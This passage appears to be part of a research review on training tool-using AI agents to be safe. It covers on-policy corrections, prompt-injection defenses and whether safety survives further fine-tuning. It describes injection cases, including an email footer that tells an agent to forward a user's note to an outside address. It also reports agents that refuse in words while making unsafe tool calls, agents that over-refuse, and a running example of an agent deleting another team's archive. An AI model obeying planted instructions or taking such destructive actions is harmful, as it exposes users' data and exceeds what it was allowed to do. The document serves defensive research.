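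These experiments use single questions, most with answers that a program can check, and none involves tools or hazards. The effect of improbable wording should carry over to agents, because the loss is the same. But the tool outputs in a run are fixed, so a resampled thought has to fit them, and a resampled action requires rerunning the environment.

Selecting the safe responses an agent is most likely to write also carries a risk that doesn't arise in mathematics. In its most likely safe response, a careless agent may still consider deleting the archive before choosing `cache`. Training on such reasoning could encourage the bad behavior, as in the earlier reward-hacking experiment, so the developer has to check the reasoning as well as the actions.

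### Telling the two problems apart

A model can write its own corrections and still train in the wrong contexts. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tried to separate the two problems in chat models. In their method, OPSA, the model $\pi_\theta$ answers a request $x$ without help. A frozen copy, $\pi_0$, reads the same answer with an added safety instruction $c$ in its context. Training then moves the model toward the copy at every token of the model's own answer:

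$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In practice they mix this divergence with its reverse. If the answer starts badly, the model gets a correction for that particular start. The table shows published scores averaged over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety score counts both harmful answers and over-refusal.

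| Training | Whose wording | Whose contexts | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | A larger teacher's | Fixed answers | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe (Lee and colleagues' method) | The model's own | Fixed answers | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | The model's own | The model's current answers | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Changing the wording accounts for the larger gain in safety, and changing the contexts accounts for most of the recovery in reasoning. But the last step doesn't isolate the effect of the contexts, because OPSA also learns from the copy's full probabilities instead of one sampled answer, and Fu and colleagues chose its safety instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. OPSA also did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt.

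Context could matter more for an agent than these figures show. The only context a chatbot creates for itself is the beginning of its answer, whereas an agent's includes everything it found, changed or failed to check in its earlier steps.

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) argues that where the contexts come from can matter as much as where the supervision comes from. Nie overtrained Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics until its score fell from 44.8% to 42.0%, then used this damaged model as a teacher. A student wrote partial answers, the teacher continued them, and the student trained on the continuations. The student scored 46.6% and also beat its teacher on tests of truthfulness and general knowledge.

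This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the original model already beat the damaged teacher on all three tests before any training. The student may have picked up few of the teacher's faults. By a rough measure, the student's and teacher's outputs had moved equally far from the original model's, which counts against that explanation, but the measure covers only word use. Gentle SFT on fixed answers scored highest in mathematics, at 51.2%, with almost no loss elsewhere, so training in fixed contexts isn't always harmful. The study tested only one small model and did not test agents.

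### Three tests of a trained agent

Whether a correction appears to have worked depends on how much of the run the tested agent controls.

| Test | In the drive example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next step on a fixed run | The agent reads a recorded folder list and note, then picks one action | Situations the agent creates for itself |
| Act freely on similar tasks | The agent cleans up a different shared drive from start to finish | Habits that depend on familiar tools |
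| Act freely in a new environment | The agent tidies a customer database with tools it has never used | Hazards absent from that environment |

An agent can pass the first test and fail the second without changing its policy at all. Suppose that after training it never deletes the archive when the context contains the note. Acting freely, it opens the note in 30% of runs, and in the others it deletes the archive half the time. The probability of deletion is

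$$\sum_h d_{\pi_\theta}(h)\,\pi_\theta(\text{delete} \mid h) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$$

On the fixed run, its score is perfect.

Agents do skip such checks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares models that write a whole plan in advance with models that act one step at a time. The step-by-step agents could query the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They queried it before only 7.3% of actions, and never queried it in 58% of the runs in which they acted. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 77.5% of tasks by planning in advance and 40.0% by acting step by step. The agents' most common fatal error was taking an action whose preconditions didn't hold, which is much like deleting a folder without checking who owns it, though the study didn't test safety training.

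High accuracy on recorded steps can also bring only modest gains when the agent performs tasks. *IntentScore* (2026) trains a model to score the actions a computer-use agent proposes. The model picked the better of two recorded actions 97.5% of the time, but using it to choose among three proposals at each step raised task success on OSWorld by only 6.9 points. One reason the paper gives is that the agent phrases its proposals differently from the recorded actions.

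Scoring an agent against fixed runs can also underrate it. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that several actions may be right at a step, but the recording contains only one of them. If the corrected drive run clears `cache`, an agent that asks the design team first gets no credit. *UItron* (2025) reports that agents operating Chinese phone apps consistently scored higher when acting freely than on recorded runs, where any deviation counts as failure. Therefore, neither a low nor a high score on fixed runs proves whether a correction worked.

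The kind of test affects how to read some results from earlier sections. SafeBranch's gain on SafetyALFRED comes from the first kind, and its 32 test tasks are the second kind. EffectWorld's shop is the third kind, and the habit of confirming destructive calls carried over to it only partly.

### The case for ordinary fine-tuning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT's reputation for memorizing comes largely from monotonous training data. One of their two tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 single moves from expert solutions and then let it play whole puzzles by itself.

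The "renamed commands" below replace words like "up" and "down" with numbers, letters or symbols. In the "ignores instructions" test, the prompt asks for numbers but the game accepts only the original words, so a high score means the agent ignored the prompt.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Ignores instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
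| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning and moves | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on reasoning and moves, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 0% |

The first row shows surface learning clearly. The commands never changed in training, so the model learned to ignore them. Giving the commands random names in each training example fixed this, and adding written reasoning helped with harder puzzles. A different model, Qwen3-8B, wrote that reasoning, so training on another model's words can work well. The trained model solved nearly every familiar puzzle even though it never trained on contexts it had generated itself.

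Sokoban is easier for SFT than office work in that the agent sees the whole board before every move. It never has to decide whether to look for a note, and a change in its habits can't make it miss facts it needs. The evidence also covers only two tasks, and Lin and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its average score on the same tests, which inflates the results.

Varying the prompts is an easy precaution for edited runs. If every corrected run has the same system prompt, a folder called `render-archive` and a note in a text file, the model can learn to avoid that folder name without reading the note. A developer can vary the names, the tools, where the ownership information appears and who may delete what. The data is then more likely to cover the contexts the agent will create, but only rollouts of the trained agent can show which ones those are.

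The twin runs suggested earlier, in which the design team has approved the deletion, are the safety version of the "ignores instructions" test. If the agent still refuses to touch `render-archive`, it has learned to avoid that folder name and is ignoring the approval.

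## Does it help to correct the agent's own mistakes?

An agent's rollouts show which situations it gets itself into, so a developer can collect corrections in exactly those situations. Researchers call many methods of this kind "on-policy", but the word covers three separate properties:

- The agent reaches the situation through its own actions.
- The agent writes the correction itself.
- The developer refreshes the data as the agent changes.

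Methods differ in where the correction comes from. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes *on-policy expert corrections*, in which the agent starts a run and a stronger model finishes it. In FATE (Yin and colleagues), the agent repairs its own failed runs. In *on-policy distillation*, a teacher model scores the words the agent produced, so the method needs no written correction.

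| Method | Who reaches the situation? | Who writes the safe output? | Are the data refreshed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut's preference pairs | Mostly other models | Mostly other models | No |
| ThinkSafe | Nobody; the prompts are fixed | The model | No |
| SafeBranch | The agent | The agent, after feedback | No |
| On-policy expert corrections | The agent | An expert | No |
| DAgger | The agent | An expert | Every round |
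| FATE | The agent | The agent, after feedback | Every round |
| On-policy distillation | The agent | Nobody; a teacher scores the agent's words | Every training step |

### An expert takes over

Lauffer and colleagues train agents to fix software bugs. They let a student model start a task, then hand the run to an expert model at a random step between 0 and 30. They don't tell the expert that another model took the earlier steps. If the expert's final patch passes the tests, they mask the student's steps and train the student on the expert's. In one run, the student fails to find the bug in 29 steps, then the expert takes over, finds it and fixes it. By contrast, DAgger collects only one expert action at a time, so it yields no finished patch to test.

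The fairest comparison uses the same expert and about the same amount of data. After training on 3,000 complete expert runs, a 32-billion-parameter student fixed 36.0% of 500 bugs, up from 31.2%. When trained instead on 2,000 expert runs and 961 runs that the student had begun, it fixed 40.0%. The difference is only 20 bugs, so chance could explain part of it, but a smaller mixture of 1,922 runs also beat 2,000 expert runs, by 23 bugs.

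Training on the student's own successful runs made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter student and made the 32-billion-parameter one much worse. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* attributes this to bad habits that survive the tests, such as reading the same files over and over. Masking the student's steps, so that they don't count toward the loss, matters for the same reason. In the same paper, leaving those steps in the loss lowered the larger model's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which erased almost the whole gain.

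These results measure coding skill, not safety, but the method could supply the same correction as DAgger in the drive example. When the agent skips the design team's note, a careful expert takes over and opens it. If the expert instead takes over after the deletion, the method produces a recovery run.

A safety version would need a filter that checks for harm and a better switching rule, since a random switch will often miss the safety-critical step. Lauffer and colleagues suggest switching when the student gets off track, which again requires a critic. The data also become outdated as training changes the student. They collected only one round, so the openings became less like the ones the student would produce.

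The expert may not need to finish the run. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares full runs that passed a success filter with short, unfiltered continuations from states the student reached. The short continuations are riskier for safety because nobody checks whether they lead to harm.

Theory gives another reason to query the expert in situations the agent itself reaches. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers an expert that is sometimes wrong, as safety critics are. An agent that learns from this expert's stored runs can need exponentially more data to match a perfect expert. Querying the expert as the agent acts can avoid this.

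### How FATE repairs a failed run

FATE has no expert. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model attempts a set of development tasks. A verifier scores each run from 0 to 1 on security, completion of the user's task, avoidance of needless refusals, and valid use of tools. Runs that fall short on any of these count as failures.
2. The same model receives the task, its failed run and the verifier's feedback, and writes eight repaired runs.
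3. The software resets the environment, executes each repair and scores it again.
4. A filter discards repairs that abandon a legitimate task, refuse needlessly or misuse tools.
5. Among the rest, the software keeps the *Pareto front*: the repairs that no other repair matches on every score and beats on at least one.
6. A combined score chooses among these, and the model trains on the chosen repairs with SFT.
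7. In a reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes eight new repairs for each failure, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

The updated model then makes new mistakes, and the cycle starts again. The main results use two rounds.

One published case shows what the filter has to sort out. A user asks the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email ends with a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to obey. With invented scores, four possible repairs might compare like this:

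| Repair | Security | Task | No needless refusal | Valid tool use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates the note and ignores the footer | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Ignores the footer but updates only part of the note | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | The first repair beats it |
| Updates the note and forwards it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Misuses a tool |
| Declines the whole request | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | Abandons the task |

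For this kind of task, a repair needs at least 0.6 for completion and 0.7 for each of the last two scores. There is no minimum for security. If the third repair had scored 0.8 for tool use, it would have joined the first on the Pareto front, because it completes slightly more of the task. The combined score would normally reject it:

$$r = \sum_m w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m (1 - z_m)$$

Here $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and the last term penalizes the worst weighted shortfall. If all eight repairs were unsafe, the software could still choose one as a training target. In the two unsafe runs that Yin and colleagues reproduce, the tool-use score was low enough to prevent this (0.40 and 0.45). Requiring a minimum security score would be a simple safeguard.

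### What FATE achieved

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on tasks that Yin and colleagues kept out of training. The first two numeric columns come from AgentDojo and the last from AgentHarm. Reflexion is a prompting method in which the agent writes notes on its earlier failures and reads them before trying again.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests complied with |
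|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion, no training | 67.4% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| Tool filter, no training | 55.2% | 31.2% | – |
| Own repairs, unchecked | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Own repairs, chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| FATE without reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| Repairs from a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
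| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

FATE clearly improved Qwen3-8B without teaching it to refuse everything. Needless refusals under attack fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, and success on tasks without an attack rose from 74.2% to 83.6%. Four other models of 8 to 15 billion parameters improved by similar amounts. But more than half the attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded.

The abstract overstates FATE's advantage over the baselines. It says FATE cut attack success by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% "compared with strong baselines", but both figures match a comparison with the untrained model: $(81.2 - 54.0)/81.2$ is 33.5%, and $(71.9 - 12.5)/71.9$ is 82.6%. The tool filter, which removes tools the task shouldn't need, lowered attack success to 55.2% without any training. FATE beats the filter by 1.2 percentage points on attack success and by a more useful 8 points on completed tasks.

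Most of the safety gain also did not require careful selection of repairs. Training on unchecked repairs achieved about 70% of FATE's reduction in attack success and 74% of its reduction in harmful compliance. Selection mattered more for usefulness. When repairs were chosen for security alone, the agent was nearly as safe as with FATE but completed only 28.6% of tasks under attack.

Training on its own successes did not improve Lauffer and colleagues' student model, but Yin and colleagues' models improved a lot when trained on their own repairs. This is probably because the repairs were made with feedback from a verifier, which can lead a model to write something it wouldn't have written otherwise.

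### The feedback stays in the prompt

FATE keeps the failed run and that feedback in the prompt during both training stages, so it trains the model to repair a failure that someone has already pointed out. SafeBranch did much worse when its training prompts kept the feedback. FATE's scores improved anyway, so some of the skill must carry over to tasks without feedback, but none of the published ablations tests whether removing the feedback would improve the scores further.

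The repair prompt also has the model write the whole corrected run at once, including the observations, whereas a deployed agent has to choose each action before it knows what the tool will return. Because the model can read the failed run, its corrected actions may rely on information the agent would not have had yet (hindsight leakage). Executing the repair shows whether the actions work, but not whether what the agent knew at each step justified them.

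The experiments also don't isolate the effect of collecting new failures each round. Scores kept improving over later rounds, but no comparison model was trained for the same number of rounds on only the first round's failures. The later gains may have come simply from more training.

### Scoring the agent's words instead of replacing them

On-policy distillation gives the teacher a smaller job. OPSA, the chat method of Fu and colleagues, is one example. In a simpler version for an agent with context $h$, the teacher, often a frozen copy of the agent, has a more helpful context $h'$, and each token $z_t$ that the agent writes gets the score

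$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid h', z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid h, z_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In the drive example, $h'$ could include a reminder to check who owns a folder. If the agent deletes the archive with probability 0.2 and the teacher with probability 0.004, the deletion scores $\ln(0.004/0.2) \approx -3.9$. If the agent clears the cache with probability 0.3 and the teacher with probability 0.6, that action scores $\ln(0.6/0.3) \approx +0.7$. The reminder affects the scores but never enters the agent's context, so this method avoids FATE's mismatch.

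However, the teacher can score only what the agent tries. If the agent never opens the design team's note, the teacher can't give a positive score to the tokens for opening it, whereas an expert that takes over can open the note itself.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, apply the method to prompt injection. The student reads text that contains a planted instruction, and the teacher reads the same text without it. Words that answer the user score well, and words that obey the attacker score badly, even within a single reply. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 text examples without tools and then tested it as an agent on AgentDojo:

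| Training | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | Adaptive attacks on text that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 92.8% | 97.9% |
| DPO on secure and insecure replies | 5.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per reply | 0.7% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 90.7% | 9.0% |

On AgentDojo, SecOPD's lead over DPO is about seven cases out of 949. Reinforcement learning was safer than both but lowered usefulness by about ten points. SecOPD's large advantage is against adaptive attacks, in which a second model learns to break the defended one. Those attacks involved only text, so nobody knows whether the advantage holds when the agent uses tools. SecOPD also trains the model to respond as if the planted instruction weren't there, so the agent is unlikely to warn the user about an attack.

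Two chat studies support training a model on scores of its own output rather than having it imitate a teacher's. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using a frozen copy of the model as the scorer in one and the teacher in the other. Models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after imitating the copy's answers and 8.1% after on-policy training. The two methods did about equally well against fixed jailbreak prompts, but an adaptive attacker broke the imitation-trained versions of two Qwen models on 12% and 4% of harmful requests, compared with 0% and 1% for the on-policy versions.

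In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also kept the teacher fixed. They distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter student on either its own text or the teacher's, and attacks succeeded less than 0.4% of the time in both cases. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the rate rose to 5.2% for the student trained on its own text and 15.5% for the one trained on the teacher's.

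These results may not carry over to agents. Fu and colleagues found that, in a small chat model, the teacher's disagreement with the student peaked within the first ten tokens of the answer. An agent's decisive choice may come thirty steps into a run, after the teacher has read all the agent's earlier mistakes. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance collapses late in unsafe answers, and that changes of style dilute the safety part of the signal. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the teacher accepts or corrects each passage the student proposes during the run, which could stop a deletion before it executes.

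Most work on distilling agents concerns skill rather than safety. *DART-SD* (2026) trains tool-using agents from the point where their own runs broke down. *ToolOPD* (2026) describes Skill-SD, in which the teacher reads short summaries of what worked and what went wrong in finished runs. In *VLA-OPD*, Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a teacher label every state a robot reaches. The same setup would suit safety if the teacher were given a written policy as extra context. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does this for language models in general and calls on-policy distillation for safety underexplored.

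### Has any study changed only the source of the corrections?

No published agent study appears to have isolated the effect of having the agent write its own corrections. The nearest comparison is in Yin and colleagues' results, between FATE, in which the agent writes its own repairs, and a baseline in which an outside model writes them. FATE did better by 2.8 points on attack success and 4.7 on harmful compliance, but this may not be due to who wrote the repairs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline included FATE's reinforcement-learning stage, in which the agent would have written its own repairs again. Without that stage, FATE scored 57.2% on attack success and 17.2% on harmful compliance, compared with 56.8% and 17.2% for the baseline. If the baseline also lacked that stage, who wrote the repairs made almost no difference.

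The other comparisons change something else. Lauffer and colleagues kept the same expert but changed who began the run. Han and colleagues and Shang and colleagues kept the same teacher but changed both whose text the student trained on and the training loss. Fu and colleagues found that the model's own answers did better than a larger teacher's, but they studied chat and filtered the two sets of answers differently.

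A clean test would save the agent's context just before each unsafe step and have both the agent and a stronger model write a replacement step from the same feedback. It would then remove the feedback, apply the same filter to both replacements, and keep only the contexts where both passed. Two copies of the agent would train with the same loss, one on the agent's replacements and the other on the stronger model's, and then attempt new tasks on their own. SafeBranch already restores the environment to these points and asks the agent for a new action, so it would only need to add the stronger model's replacements.

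## Does the safe behavior survive new situations and further training?

After teaching an agent to leave the design team's archive alone, a developer will probably train it again to make it better at its job. Users will also give it tools and requests that the edited runs never covered. Safety can also fail in a more basic way, when a model refuses in words but makes the tool call anyway.

### Refusing in words while acting

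In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages. They sent each model 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Anyone who judged these runs by the refusal alone would have counted them as safe.

Fetching a page does little harm by itself, so this figure is better evidence that an agent's text can contradict its tool calls than that the agents did damage. The same mismatch would be serious if the drive agent wrote "I shouldn't remove another team's files" and deleted the archive in the same turn. Mistral-7B showed the opposite mismatch. It called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from memory. A developer therefore has to check both the calls and the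 text.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tools. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used 20 fixed rules to detect unsafe calls, such as one that leaves out a required approval. Their main measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

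The figure ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-70B refused about as many harmful requests in chat as Qwen did (76% and 75%), but its figure was 23%, so a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of its actions. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the figure for every model, but Qwen's was still 39%.

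The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording of AgentHarm's harmful requests fixed and changed only the instructions and tools around them. The table shows how often four of the eight models it tested refused.

| Model | Chat without tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act with the tools |
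|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less once they could see the tools, even when the instructions told them to reply in words. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without supplying any tools had no consistent effect. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the scoring method also changes at that point, from a judge model that reads the answer to a program that checks for the harmful call.

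The models still seem to recognize harmful requests when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues could identify these requests from the models' internal activations, but the harm signal had to be stronger before the models refused. Gupta and colleagues restored an internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This stopped 13–90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. Strengthening refusal evidently doesn't lead models to safer actions, so an agent that should finish the task also needs examples of safe continuations.

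### Can refusals written as text change tool calls?

Nawal and colleagues also trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. None of this data mentioned tools. They then repeated the test with the web tool, using different harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call | Harmless requests that led to a call |
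|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

Learning to refuse in text clearly reduced harmful tool calls in the first three models and left ordinary tool use almost intact. In the last three, the training broke tool use. Qwen repeated tool-call tokens, and the other two stopped calling the tool. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and used the same settings for all of them, so gentler settings might have avoided some of the failures.

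SecOPD, which also trained on text without tools, greatly reduced successful attacks on an agent, so text data can help, but a developer can't assume that it will. When an edited run inserts a refusal, the developer has to remove the unsafe call from the training targets and should include the deployment tool descriptions in the context. Without those descriptions, the model is trained to refuse in the setting where it already refuses most.

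### Safety first, helpfulness second

Plaut's experiments on ToolEmu test what happens when a developer trains an agent to be safe and then to be helpful. Plaut had 27 models attempt all 144 tasks, for a total of 3,888 runs, to build preference pairs for training. Two judge models scored each run for safety and for helpfulness, and two runs of the same task formed a pair if their scores differed by at least two points. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits. In the main results, one judge supplied the scores used to train a model and the other graded the trained model.

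Training on safety pairs made the agents much safer, even though each pair compared whole runs, an approach that failed in SafeBranch's household tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Plaut had many more safe runs to choose from. ToolEmu also gives high safety scores to an agent that stops to ask the user, which is easier to learn than finishing a household task safely.

A second round of DPO then trained the safe agents on helpfulness pairs. Plaut measures how much of the safety survived with

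$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is an agent trained only on safety, $H$ one trained only on helpfulness, and $S,H$ one trained on safety and then helpfulness. If the three agents scored 2.4, 1.4 and 2.3 for safety, persistence would be $0.9/1.0 = 90\%$.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, which covers three models, persistence averaged 94% at the usual DPO setting ($\beta = 0.1$) and 90% at a setting that lets the model change more ($\beta = 0.05$). The lowest result for any model was 79%. In a later version, which adds a fourth model, the average is 84%, and the wording of the title changed from safety training "persists" to "may persist".

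The more cautious title suits the evidence, because persistence would also be close to 100% if the second round of training did very little. Helpfulness training alone barely raised the original models' helpfulness, which was already between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3. Plaut points out that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model can't explain the result, since the safety round had the same penalty and changed the agents far more. But a weak helpfulness signal would produce the same pattern. The experiment also used only one benchmark and one training method, and both rounds used the same kind of task.

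Reversing the order gave inconclusive results. Only 9% or 38% of the helpfulness gains remained after safety training, depending on $\beta$, and the margins of error were very wide.

The agents did not end up both safe and helpful, which is evidence against Plaut's suggestion that there may be several equally good ways to be helpful and that safety training steers the agent toward a safe one. Across all the training runs, each one-point gain in helpfulness came with a loss of about 0.83 points of safety. Training on the average of the two scores only moved the agents along this same trade-off, although the data included runs by GPT-5, which averaged 2.6 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness.

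### Harmless training that leads to harm

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that safe behavior persisted much less. They took models that already had their developers' safety training, fine-tuned them on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, and then gave them harmful tasks of the same type.

| Model and training | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
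|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

The models did more harm after training partly because they became better at completing tasks. Before training, Llama could complete only 2% of ordinary web tasks, so it probably failed at many harmful ones that it was willing to attempt. Qwen and GLM refused more harmful web tasks after training, yet completed far more of them. The drop in refusals on all five coding models is better evidence that the training made them more willing to do harm. Llama scored 72% on ordinary coding tasks both before and after training, which would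 also suggest that it became more willing rather than more capable, but elsewhere the paper gives 84% for what appears to be the same trained model.

The loss fits the earlier finding that safety training may change little beyond a model's first few words. Before the web training, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterward, the model became much more likely to open by starting the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Using an automatic search to find better openings avoided most of this drop. The opening must still be supplied during deployment because it doesn't change the agent's parameters.

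Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Plaut's agents had learned safety from tool-use runs, whereas those in the second study had only their developers' original safety training. That original training is a weak starting point for agents, since all 16 open models that Plaut tested before any new training scored poorly on ToolEmu's safety scale. For the later training, one study used DPO, which penalizes movement away from the safe reference model, and the other used SFT, which does not. Neither study separates the effects of these factors.

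*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that checking safety once, at release, is not enough, because companies keep adapting coding agents to their own software. Unsafe behavior can return while scores on ordinary tasks stay level or improve, so developers can't detect it from those scores. To test whether safe behavior lasts, a developer can train an agent on corrected runs, fine-tune it on ordinary work and measure its safety again. Developers can also mix the two kinds of data, which made SCOPE's agent better at both ordinary tasks and avoiding attacks.

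### Why stock refusals are easy to forget

The wording of the safe response may affect how long the safe behavior lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals are fragile because the model would rarely produce them in that context on its own, and because it gives nearly the same one whatever the request. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of answers.

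Zhang and colleagues measure the first property with *perplexity* under the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

After Mistral-7B had trained on stock refusals, its safe responses had a perplexity of 30 under the original model, which means that the original model gave each token a typical probability of 1/30, or about 3%. After training on more natural explanations, the perplexity was 2.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of 36%.

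In one experiment, a Llama model learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal in about 100 training steps. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. The refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as that from a natural response, and an arbitrary string produced one about seven times as large. The model can evidently learn a stock refusal without connecting it to why the request is harmful. Later training on ordinary answers can then easily undo the refusal, because nothing else the model has learned supports it.

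To get more natural training targets, Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model to analyze how and why each request was harmful. They trained base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then on another 10,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer before and after the second round of training.

| Model | Stock refusals | A chat model's usual answers | Explanations of the harm |
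|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

The explanations gave the safest model both before and after the second round of training, but safety still fell sharply. They also didn't consistently slow the forgetting. Qwen lost 30 percentage points with explanations and 26 with stock refusals, so the version trained on explanations was safer after the second round only because it started safer. Lower perplexity went with a smaller rise in harm within each of the three settings (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation was only 0.28 across all of them together.

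For preference training, the remedy is to choose safe answers from the model's own samples. The model writes 50 answers to each prompt. One scoring model gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ for helpfulness, and another gives it a score $c_i$ for harm, which is negative if the answer is safe. Apart from a small tolerance on the safety limit, the preferred answer is

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i:\,c_i < 0} r_i c_i$$

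An answer with $r = 2$ and $c = -3$ scores −6, which beats the −2.5 of a terse refusal with $r = 0.5$ and $c = -5$. The rejected answer is normally the most harmful of the 50. If none of the 50 is safe, the prompt is dropped, which could remove the cases a model most needs training on.

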